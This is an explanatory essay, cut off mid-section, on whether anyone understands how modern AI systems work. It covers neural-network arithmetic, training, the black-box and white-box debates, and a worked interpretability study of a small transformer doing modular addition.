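# Is it true that nobody knows how modern AI systems work?

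## What the claim says and what it could mean

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the academics Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel object to claims of this kind, arguing that people know the structure of such systems because people designed and built them. Both sides are talking about neural networks, the technology inside chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT and inside most other recent AI. Whether the two statements contradict each other depends on what "how it works" means, who "we" are, and how much a person has to know before it counts as understanding.

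### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation that contains a great many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by one of these numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, the adjustable numbers 0.5 and −0.25, and a function that replaces any negative sum with zero. For the inputs 3 and 2, the sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. For the inputs 1 and 4, the sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it outputs 0.

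The stored numbers 0.5 and −0.25 are parameters, or weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The results 1 and 0 are activations, temporary values that the network computes for each input. In a full network, the activations of one layer of neurons are the inputs to the next. One complete run from input to output is a forward pass.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*), and turns each token into numbers. The network then calculates a probability for every token that could come next, in a step called the forward pass. A chatbot writes by picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the text and running the calculation again.

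According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the parameters of a large language model can number in the billions or trillions, and nobody knows beforehand which values would work well. So researchers start with random values and train the network on an enormous amount of text, with the simple objective of predicting the next word of any snippet. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

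Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared this to growing a tomato plant, where the gardener waters and weeds but still can't say how the plant works. Amodei uses a similar comparison, which he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. In it, developers set the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses a species and puts up a trellis. The mechanisms inside the model then emerge from those choices.

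### Four questions in one

Someone who asks how a modern AI system works may be asking which arithmetic operations, in which order, turn the input into the output. They may also be asking about training, or how the data, the objective and the update rule produced the system's particular parameters.

A person may also want to know what method the network learned. Suppose a language model adds two numbers correctly. It may carry digits as a schoolchild does, retrieve sums that were common in its training text, or follow a procedure that isn't in any textbook. The training objective rewards a correct next token, however the model computes it. The method is a property of the trained network, whether or not anyone has identified it.

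Finally, one can ask why a system gave a particular answer. A mortgage applicant turned down by a bank's software wants to know this, and Amodei notes that the law requires an explanation for such decisions. His example is a model that summarizes a financial document. He writes that we have no idea, "at a specific or precise level", why it picks certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. In context, his sentence is mostly about the learned method and the reasons for particular answers. He does not say that the arithmetic is unknown, and he lists the choices developers make about training.

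### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists faced a version of this problem decades earlier, when they studied brains. In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) proposed that understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels. An ordinary chess program that people wrote line by line, without a neural network, can illustrate these levels.

The top level is the task, meaning what the machine does and why that is the appropriate thing to do. The chess program receives a position and has to return a legal move that helps it win. The middle level is the algorithm and the representation it operates on. Our program might store the board as a list of 64 squares, then try every legal move and every reply, continuing four moves deep. It then scores the resulting positions by counting pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook, and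 picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best replies. The bottom level is the physical implementation, which consists of the processor, the memory and the currents in the transistors.

Marr stressed that these levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds two numbers from right to left may be following the same algorithm as a cash register, though the two are made of completely different materials. Two inventors built an unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. Many algorithms can also do the same task. A second chess program might not search at all and instead look up each position in a giant table of past games. Against a casual opponent, the two programs could be hard to tell apart until the game reached a position missing from the table.

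Marr emphasized that different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. He had learned this from his own mistake. He and the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio once proposed an algorithm that the brain might use to match the images from the two eyes, but perceptual experiments then showed that the brain does not use it. They were wrong only about the algorithm, which is the middle level, and their account of the task still held.

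Here are the four questions laid against Marr's scheme.

| Question | Marr's level | An ordinary chess program | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arithmetic does it perform? | Implementation | The instructions the processor executes | The multiplications and additions of the forward pass |
| How was it trained? | None of the three | No training: programmers wrote it | Repeated nudges to the parameters, on a large body of text |
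| What method did it learn? | Algorithm | Search four moves ahead and count pieces, as the programmers specified | Whatever procedure the training produced |
| Why this answer? | Usually the algorithm, applied to one input | "This line wins a knight" | The steps that led from this prompt to this token |

The task has no row of its own because it is the least disputed part. Ku and colleagues, who apply Marr's levels to language models, start their analysis with the task because people define the training objective explicitly and so understand it well. They write that the algorithms and representations, by contrast, come from training and are often opaque.

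Two of the placements in the table are less tidy than they look. One is the arithmetic. Strictly, Marr's bottom level is hardware, and the multiplications of a forward pass would be the same on any chip, so the forward pass could be called the algorithm and the middle level declared known. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) dismisses this as a trivial application of Marr's scheme, because it leaves out what the activations represent and what procedure the arithmetic carries out. With the chess program, it would be like explaining how it chooses its moves with a printout of every instruction the processor executed. The printout would be correct, but an opponent would still have to work out how far ahead the program looks. Much of the disagreement over whether anyone understands AI is about whether such a printout counts as an explanation.

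Training is the other awkward case, because Marr's scheme has no place for it. Thirty years later, Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, called this a surprising omission and proposed adding learning as a level above the task. His reason was that people who know how to make a machine learn to recognize objects can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithms the machine ends up with. He noted that some researchers regard that knowledge as a perfectly adequate explanation by itself, but he held that full understanding takes all the levels.

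In the same report, Poggio printed remarks from colleagues who disagreed with him about where learning belongs. Joel Leibo did not see how a description at the level of learning could ever be a complete description of a system. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own theory, algorithm and mechanism, in addition to those of the finished skill. Nishihara's arrangement suits language models rather well. People specified the objective and update rule of the training run, but the trained model is a second system, and nobody specified its algorithm. A complete account of training may narrow the possibilities for how the trained model works, but it does not automatically explain the model.

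The explanation for why the system gave a particular answer can be at any level. The chess program might lose a game because its computer overheated, which is a physical explanation, or accept a draw because a programmer told it to value draws, which is an explanation in terms of the task. Marr made the same point about vision. He said the afterimage of a light bulb should be explained by physical mechanisms, but the way a line drawing of a cube seems to flip needs more than a physical explanation.

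### Two senses of "black box"

The claim usually comes with the term "black box", which has two meanings. In the strict sense, a black box is a system whose inside is hidden from everyone, or from everyone but its owner. In a looser sense, it is a system whose inside people can see but can't understand. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose 2015 book popularized the term for algorithms, described a system with visible inputs and outputs where "we cannot tell how one becomes the other", which fits both senses.

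As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes models that are too complex for anyone to follow from models that are closed because a company owns them. One example is software that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it, but its documentation indicates that it isn't especially complex, and they could probably understand it if they had access. By contrast, when a developer publishes a language model's parameters, anyone can read them all and record every activation, but, as Quanta Magazine puts it, all these numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

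Commercial chatbots are usually black boxes to their users in both senses. Ku and colleagues point out that the companies behind many leading systems keep the training data and weights private, so outsiders can study only the systems' behavior. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) attributes this to limited access rather than to the technology, since anyone who has the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Amodei's company has the weights of its own models, so his sentence can only refer to the looser sense.

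The two senses also call for different remedies, so the ambiguity matters politically. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, recalls that when AI ethics advocates attacked black boxes years ago, they were complaining about undisclosed data and design choices, not the internal mathematics. One example was the systems that banks used for loan decisions. A company can end that kind of opacity by publishing documents, and Salvaggio calls the secrecy "a policy decision". Disclosure would not end the other kind, which requires research. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) likewise separates the claim that we do not know how an algorithm works from the criticism that secrecy blocks public scrutiny. A company that says "nobody understands it" when asked about its training data is answering a question about disclosure with a claim about scientific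 understanding.

### Who "nobody" is, and what counts as understanding

"Nobody" can also have several meanings, one of which is that the general public doesn't know. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes the data. Only 28% correctly said that a chatbot answering a question is guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned, while 45% thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better than the rest. The respondents who answered incorrectly lacked knowledge that any engineer at an AI company has.

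It can also mean the makers, as when Amodei used "we" for Anthropic and the field at large. Or it can mean everyone, as when VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, reported in September that "the world's smartest minds" admit they do not fully understand their AI. The claim about everyone is the strongest, because one outsider with a good explanation would refute it, whereas a claim about the public could stay true for decades after scientists had worked everything out.

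The word "fully" in that report matters too. Henry attended a university AI day in November 2026 at which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups fully understand how systems like GPT or Claude work. The options included computer scientists, employees of the big labs, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The slide's answer was that no one does and that AIs are black boxes. Henry had come to give a talk arguing that AI is *not* a black box, but he agreed with the first half of the answer because of the word "fully". He compared AI systems to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

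Marr required an explanation at all three levels before anyone could claim to have understood a device "completely". Most of what people ordinarily call understanding falls well short of that. Amodei himself mentions economies, snowflakes and human brain development as things we understand in principle but not in detail. He describes progress in interpretability, the research that tries to explain trained networks from the inside, as "not an all-or-nothing matter". Partial knowledge can be very useful. A chess player who learns only that the program looks four moves ahead, and not how it scores a position, can set traps that take six moves.

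## What is fully known: the arithmetic and the training procedure

The arithmetic inside a language model is known because programmers wrote it as code. They also wrote the rule that adjusts the parameters during training. Lillicrap and Kording note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students in their courses come to understand those lines. The August 2026 release of a widely used textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*, has chapters on neural networks, the design of language models and how to train them, but its chapter on interpretability is about half written.

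### A network small enough to understand

Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, a set of university lecture slides, works through a network with two inputs, x and y, each of them 0 or 1. The output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function that programmers call "exclusive or". Two neurons feed the output:

h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Here max(0, …) replaces any negative sum with zero. The −1 in h2 is a bias, a parameter that a neuron adds to its sum whatever the input is. Counting the weights that equal 1 and the biases that equal 0, the network has nine parameters. These are its activations and output for every possible input:

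| x | y | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every number in this table has an obvious meaning. The activation h1 counts how many inputs are 1, and h2 is 1 only when both are. The output is the number of 1s in the input, minus 2 when both inputs are 1.

That description also lets us predict the network's output for inputs that aren't in the table, and so find where the method fails. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs, so 2 and 0 must give the same output as 1 and 1, which is 0. The inputs 3 and 0 give −1, which makes no sense as an answer to the original question.

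One such neuron provably could not do the job. Whatever its weights, its weighted sums for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Correct answers would require the sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0) to be 1 each, for a total of 2, and the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) to be zero or less, for a total of at most zero. No choice of weights satisfies both requirements.

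In this case a person picked the parameters. Researchers have also worked out the methods that some small trained networks use, but that takes much more effort.

### The forward pass of a language model

Language models combine neurons like these with another operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced this design, the transformer, and Jurafsky and Martin call it the standard architecture for large language models.

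The forward pass starts by looking up each token of the text in a large table of parameters. The table has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, and each row is a list of numbers called an embedding. In Kimi K3, a model whose parameters the Beijing company Moonshot AI has published, the vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens and each embedding has 7,168 numbers, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. This table alone therefore holds more than a billion parameters.

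The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does attention first and neurons afterwards. Attention mixes information between tokens. For each token, the model multiplies its list by three grids of parameters and gets three new lists, which engineers named the query, the key and the value. To update one token, the model compares that token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it. The comparison is a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the model uses the shares to take a weighted average of the values. In one line:

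Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the tokens' queries, keys and values, QKᵀ is the table of all the scores, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Software can't just divide each score by the sum of the scores because some scores are negative, as the lecture slides of the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* explain.

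Suppose a query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the two keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot products are 4 and 0. The keys have four entries, so the model divides the dot products by √4 = 2 to get 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If the corresponding values are 10 and 20, the result is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20 = 11.2.

Without the division by 2, the shares would have been 0.98 and 0.02, with nearly everything on one token. *Attention Is All You Need* gives this as the reason for the division. Long keys produce large scores, which make softmax almost insensitive to small changes. Training works through small changes, so it then has very little information to use. The researchers knew exactly what the division does to the numbers, but wrote only that they "suspect" this is why it helps.

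A layer runs many copies of this operation, called heads, side by side, each with its own parameters. K3 has 96 of them. The model adds the heads' output to each token's list, then passes the list to the neurons, which work much like h1 and h2. It adds the neurons' output to the list too, and the next layer begins. K3 has 93 layers.

Designers keep changing the details. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that 69 of those 93 layers use a variant of attention that takes less computation, and that K3 omits the extra numbers most transformers use to mark each token's position. In K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot released on November 4, 2026, the company replaced the attention in the other 24 layers with a version that picks out at most 2,048 token positions for each query. People made each of these changes on purpose, and anyone can look them up in the published files.

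After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list of numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Before softmax, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores in the example double, and the most likely token's probability rises to 0.87. Another setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Moonshot AI tested K3 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, and used a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks such as science questions. The random numbers come from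 an ordinary generator, so an engineer who fixes its starting value gets the same draws again.

### How training changes the parameters

Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the model was. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, the loss would be about 0.4 if the text continued with the most likely candidate (probability 0.67) and about 2.4 if it continued with the least likely (0.09).

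The update is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter, a weight, currently 0.5, that multiplies the input. For an input of 2, the model outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the correct output, or target, is 3. The loss in this example is the square of the error, which is simpler than a language model's loss, so it equals (1 − 3)² = 4.

The training algorithm next computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. Calculus gives it as 2 × error × input = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8, so a small increase in the weight lowers the loss by about eight times as much. For example, raising the weight by 0.01 to 0.51 changes the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss by about 0.08, to 3.92.

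The update rule moves the weight against the slope, by an amount that depends on a number called the step size. With a step size of 0.05:

new weight = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

The model now outputs 1.8, and the loss has fallen from 4 to (1.8 − 3)² = 1.44. A second update takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to 0.52, and more updates bring the weight closer to 1.5, which gives an output of exactly 3. With a step size of 0.3, the first update would have taken the weight to 2.9, the output to 5.8 and the loss to 7.84, which is higher than at the start.

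This procedure is gradient descent. A real network has a slope for every parameter, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes them all in one sweep from the output back to the input, reusing each layer's results for the layer before it. The ideas are old. *Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Minneker (2026), dates backpropagation to 1986 and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which already adjusted its weights according to its prediction errors, to 1958.

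Developers now use more elaborate versions of the rule. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, describes a first training phase on 15.5 trillion tokens. The team modified an existing update rule because it made training unstable, and reported that the run then finished without any sudden jumps in the loss. K3 added a new kind of connection between layers, which Raschka says improves results slightly but consistently and adds about 4% to the training cost. Engineers can write out exactly what each of these changes does to the numbers, but they usually find out whether a change helps by trying it.

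In one sense, training explains every parameter in a finished model. The weight in the small example is 1.14 after two updates because it started at 0.5 and gained 0.4 and then 0.24. Each parameter of K3 has a similar but much longer history. That history fully explains how the parameter got its value, but it is almost no help in working out what the parameter does. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges illustrates this with a poem about bees that Claude wrote on request. Gyges could say that the training data contained poems, bees and poems about bees, but had no idea how the network's numbers produced this poem.

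No one can take in all the training data, either. Lillicrap and Kording observe that a person could look through a collection of training images and their labels without meaningfully understanding the whole. A person could not finish reading 15.5 trillion tokens. Engineers know the training set from records of its contents and from samples.

### Human feedback and reinforcement learning

After this first phase, called pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model might continue with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore train it further in a phase called post-training.

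Developers often start with example conversations that show a chatbot behaving well. The loss and the update rule stay the same, and only the data changes. Gyges describes the model as still doing autocomplete, but only for the kind of text a chatbot would write.

Human feedback can come next. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train another network, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual setup, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. For scores of 2 and 1, this comes to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

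In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes many answers of its own, and the reward model scores them. The update rule makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. For some tasks, an automatic check can replace the reward model, such as running tests on a program the language model wrote. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report for the model of that name, describes reinforcement learning on general tasks, coding and agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools.

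The use of a reward model complicates the claim that people fully know the training procedure. The pretraining objective fits in one formula, but the objective of the human-feedback stage includes the reward model, which is itself a trained network. Developers know how they built this network and can read every one of its parameters, but nobody wrote down how it scores one answer higher than another.

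A reward, like the pretraining objective, specifies only the result, so two methods that pass the same tests earn the same score. Trott, a language model researcher, separates what is known from what isn't in roughly this way in the essay *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* Engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but they don't always know why it ends up able to do other things, or how it does them.

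### From nine parameters to 2.8 trillion

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. When the Chinese company Moonshot published them on July 27, 2026, it became the largest model whose parameters anyone could download, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The parameters take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Open models of similar scale also come from outside China, such as the trillion-parameter model that the French company Mistral released in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

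K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. In most of its layers, the neurons are divided into 896 blocks called experts, and a small calculation picks 16 of them for each token. Training determines which tokens go to which expert. Despite the name, developers don't assign each expert a subject.

The arithmetic is the same kind as in the nine-parameter example. If a person did one multiplication per second, nonstop, for each of those 104 billion parameters, one forward pass for one token would take about 3,300 years. The person would then have the right probabilities but still wouldn't know why the most likely token was the most likely. The meaning of h1 was clear in the small network because there were only four possible inputs and two neurons. K3 has too many possible inputs for anyone to list, and its neurons have no labels.

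Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that machines made of simple units "can behave in a very complicated manner when the number of units is large", a line Jurafsky and Martin quote at the start of a chapter.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that size may not be the only reason networks are hard to understand. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing, so a person can hold the whole method in mind. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, although people have written instruction books for it for a very long time. A network that plays Go well may be complicated because good play is complicated. The same could be true of a model that has learned millions of unconnected facts, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns carry them.

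This is a conjecture, and they allowed that someone might one day find a compact description. They also noted that the prospects are far better for a neural network than for a brain, because researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment on it.

### What a person can do with the weights

Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat a forward pass as often as they like. Apart from small rounding differences between runs, the same input gives the same probabilities. Researchers can also change one word of the input and run the model again from the same starting state, which psychologists can't do with a person.

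The holder can also record every activation. In K3, each token's list of 7,168 numbers changes at each of 93 layers. That makes about 667,000 numbers per token, not counting the activations inside the layers.

One can also change an activation in the middle of a forward pass and let the rest of the calculation continue. If we hold h2 at zero in the small network and run all four inputs again, the output for (1, 1) changes from 0 to 2, and the other three outputs stay the same. Someone who had never seen the formulas could conclude from this that h2 matters only when both inputs are 1. Anthropic did something similar to Claude when it strengthened one internal pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense.

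Finally, the holder can keep training the model with new data or a new objective, which requires the update rule as well as the weights. Lillicrap and Kording remark that a trained network is of little use, beyond the task it already does, to someone with no idea how the learning worked. Further training lets a small team adapt a model that it could never have afforded to train from scratch.

### The dispute over "white boxes"

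In 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued that neural networks are white boxes because anyone who has a network can read and change everything inside it at almost no cost. Doing the same with a person would mean opening the skull. She used "white box" to describe access, as in computer security, where a white-box attack or test is carried out with full view of the system's internals.

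Her critics agreed that people can inspect the weights but objected to calling the models white boxes. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to an essay by Belrose and Quintin Pope, calls having the weights a reason for hope, but says there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". Another critic asked what a typical software engineer would call a one-terabyte program in machine code, the instructions that a processor executes. The engineer could look at every bit and step through every instruction. The critic predicted that most engineers would still call the program closer to a black box, and that most would deny that anyone could analyze it without effort.

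Belrose answered that a neural network has gradients, which makes it importantly different from that program. Given a trillion weights, she could train the network to do many new things, while a terabyte of machine code would be very hard to reshape. The critic replied that being easy to reshape is different from being easy to understand. A box with many knobs is adjustable but may still be hard to understand. Anyone can understand an old thermostat after a 30-second explanation, even if its dial is broken and it can't be adjusted.

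The critic told Belrose that an intuitive answer to why a model produced one output and not another might take decades of work. She did not deny it. She said that no complete description of a language model would be intuitive, because it's too complex to fit in anyone's head, and that researchers can at best interpret selected parts. They disagreed less about these facts than about how much they matter for safety. Belrose thought that gradient-based training could control a model well enough without a full explanation of its insides, and her critics did not.

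"White box" is therefore a fair term for access to a model's internals, if the speaker defines it. But it is a misleading answer to whether people understand how a model works, because most listeners will take it as a yes.

### What companies keep secret

Trott doesn't know ChatGPT's training details or weights, but he notes that OpenAI's employees presumably do, even if no single employee knows all of them. He calls such information "knowable and known".

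The release of K3 shows how quickly a company can end this kind of ignorance. When Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, the news summary *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the number of active parameters among the undisclosed details, along with the training datasets and methods. By the end of the month, the model card gave the number as 104 billion, and nobody had to research the model to find it.

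Openness also comes in degrees, as Trott points out. Some developers publish only the weights, some also publish the training data, and some add the training code. A researcher with the weights but not the data can run every experiment described above but can't check whether a test question and its answer were in the training set. A correct answer might therefore be memorized from the training text.

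Secrecy also keeps outsiders from running such experiments on the strongest models. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with an interest in contrasting Chinese and Western companies, accuses the Western ones of creating an oligopoly by keeping their technology proprietary. It also reported that when K3 was released, it ranked third in Artificial Analysis's overall comparison, behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent researchers with the hardware to run K3 could therefore examine a model close to the best available.

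## The learned computation, shown in a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do addition modulo 113 and then worked out how the network did it. Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 90 = 140, and 140 − 113 = 27. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

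The researchers chose everything about this network that a developer can choose. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 weights, based on the dimensions they list. It received two numbers and an equals sign, and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113) for 40,000 updates, and tested it on the rest.

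The trained network got nearly all the unseen sums right, so it must have been using a method that works for any two numbers, not memorized answers. The researchers couldn't see what that method was from anything they had chosen. The code describes attention and neurons, the data consists of sums and their answers, and the weights are 227,000 decimal numbers. A person might do these sums with simple carries, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) remark in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but the network used a different method, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

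Lillicrap and Kording had described this gap in 2019 for networks that recognize images. Short training code produced millions of weights, and nobody could explain how those weights tell a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. They said an intermediate description would close the gap if it let a programmer write a good network directly, without training it. They had no such description for image recognition or Go. Nanda and colleagues came close to one for addition modulo 113.

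### Addition by rotation

On a clock with 113 hours, you can add 50 and 90 by moving the hand forward 50 hours from the top and then another 90. The hand passes the top once and stops at 27. You don't need to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

The network does this with coordinates, the cosine and sine of an angle, which together fix a point on a circle. For each number a, the network's embedding table holds approximately cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding 1 to a moves the point 1/113 of a turn at frequency 1, as on the clock, and 40/113 of a turn at frequency 40. Plotted against a, the cosine and sine are waves.

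The attention heads and neurons then combine the waves for a and b into the waves for their sum, according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

At frequency 1, 50 has cosine −0.935 and sine 0.354, and 90 has cosine 0.288 and sine −0.958. The first identity gives (−0.935 × 0.288) − (0.354 × −0.958) = 0.07, which is also the cosine for 27.

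Finally, the output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

score of c = cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. Here that happens only if c is the right answer.

But with frequency 1 alone, 27 would score 1 and its neighbor 28 would score 0.998. Small inaccuracies in the network could erase that difference, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. At frequency 40, neighboring numbers are more than a third of a turn apart, so 27 still scores 1 but 28 scores −0.61. With these two frequencies, the totals are 2 for 27 and about 0.39 for 28.

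Frequencies 1 and 40 are only an illustration. The trained network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for 50 + 90 with both sets of frequencies. It counts every wave equally, although the trained network gives its five waves somewhat different strengths.

| Candidate answer | Frequencies 1 and 40 | The network's five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (correct) | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 0.39 | −1.97 |
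| 24 | 1.91 | 1.08 |
| 43 | 0.11 | 2.59 |

With two frequencies, the wrong answer 24 scores almost as high as the right one, but with the five frequencies the network uses, no wrong answer scores above 2.59. The margin is the same for every other sum, because a candidate's score depends only on its distance from the right answer.

### Testing the explanation by removing parts

The researchers' first clue was that the values in nearly every part of the network rose and fell at regular intervals. The Fourier transform, a standard technique, splits any list of numbers into waves, and a list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. Only six of these had more than negligible strength in the embedding table, and the later parts of the network used five of those six.

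They then checked for the trigonometric identity, which requires the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines, in equal amounts. At frequency 14, the output weights combined the neurons' activations into 44.6 times the cosine product minus 43.6 times the sine product. The match was similar at the other four frequencies.

A pattern like this might have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also removed parts of the network's calculation and measured the loss, which was about 0.00000024 for the intact network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss significantly. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers also deleted the ten patterns in the neurons' activations that the output weights use (a cosine and a sine for each frequency). This raised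 the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

In another test, the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, fitting one strength for each of the five waves. The loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. The formula performed better because it left out the noise in the network's scores.

These tests could easily have given the opposite result. For example, if the network had still relied on a table of memorized sums, removing everything except the five frequencies would have worsened its performance.

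The 2023 analysis described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for a closely related network with a simpler form of attention. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area under the whole curve, which equals the required wave. Researchers needed almost two more years to explain this single layer of 512 neurons, in a network that was already the field's standard example.

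### What the training curves did not show

Early in training, before it learned this method, the network got every training sum right but failed on sums left out of training. After about 10,000 updates, its accuracy on those sums climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they measured how much the network relied on them at each point in training. For the first 1,400 updates, the network memorized the training sums. Between updates 1,400 and 9,400, the wave method formed while the loss on both the training sums and the unseen sums stayed flat. After that, the memorized answers faded and the results on the unseen sums jumped. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a part of the update rule that keeps shrinking all the weights and so favors the method that needs smaller ones.

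For about 8,000 updates, then, the network was changing its method, but the loss curves, which developers normally watch, did not show it. The measurements that revealed the change were available only in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues said they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

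Researchers took longer to explain why training produces waves. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network without attention and proved that the frequencies compete inside each neuron. The frequency with the largest and best-aligned random starting values wins. The proof links the training procedure to the learned method, but it came three years after researchers had found the method by examining trained networks.

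### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on addition modulo 59. They called the method described above the Clock and found a second method, the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 9 + 5 all come to 2. The midpoint between 12 and 2 lies on the line through 1 and 7, and so do the midpoints of the other two pairs. Each answer has its own line through the center, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. The lines cut the circle into slices, hence the name.

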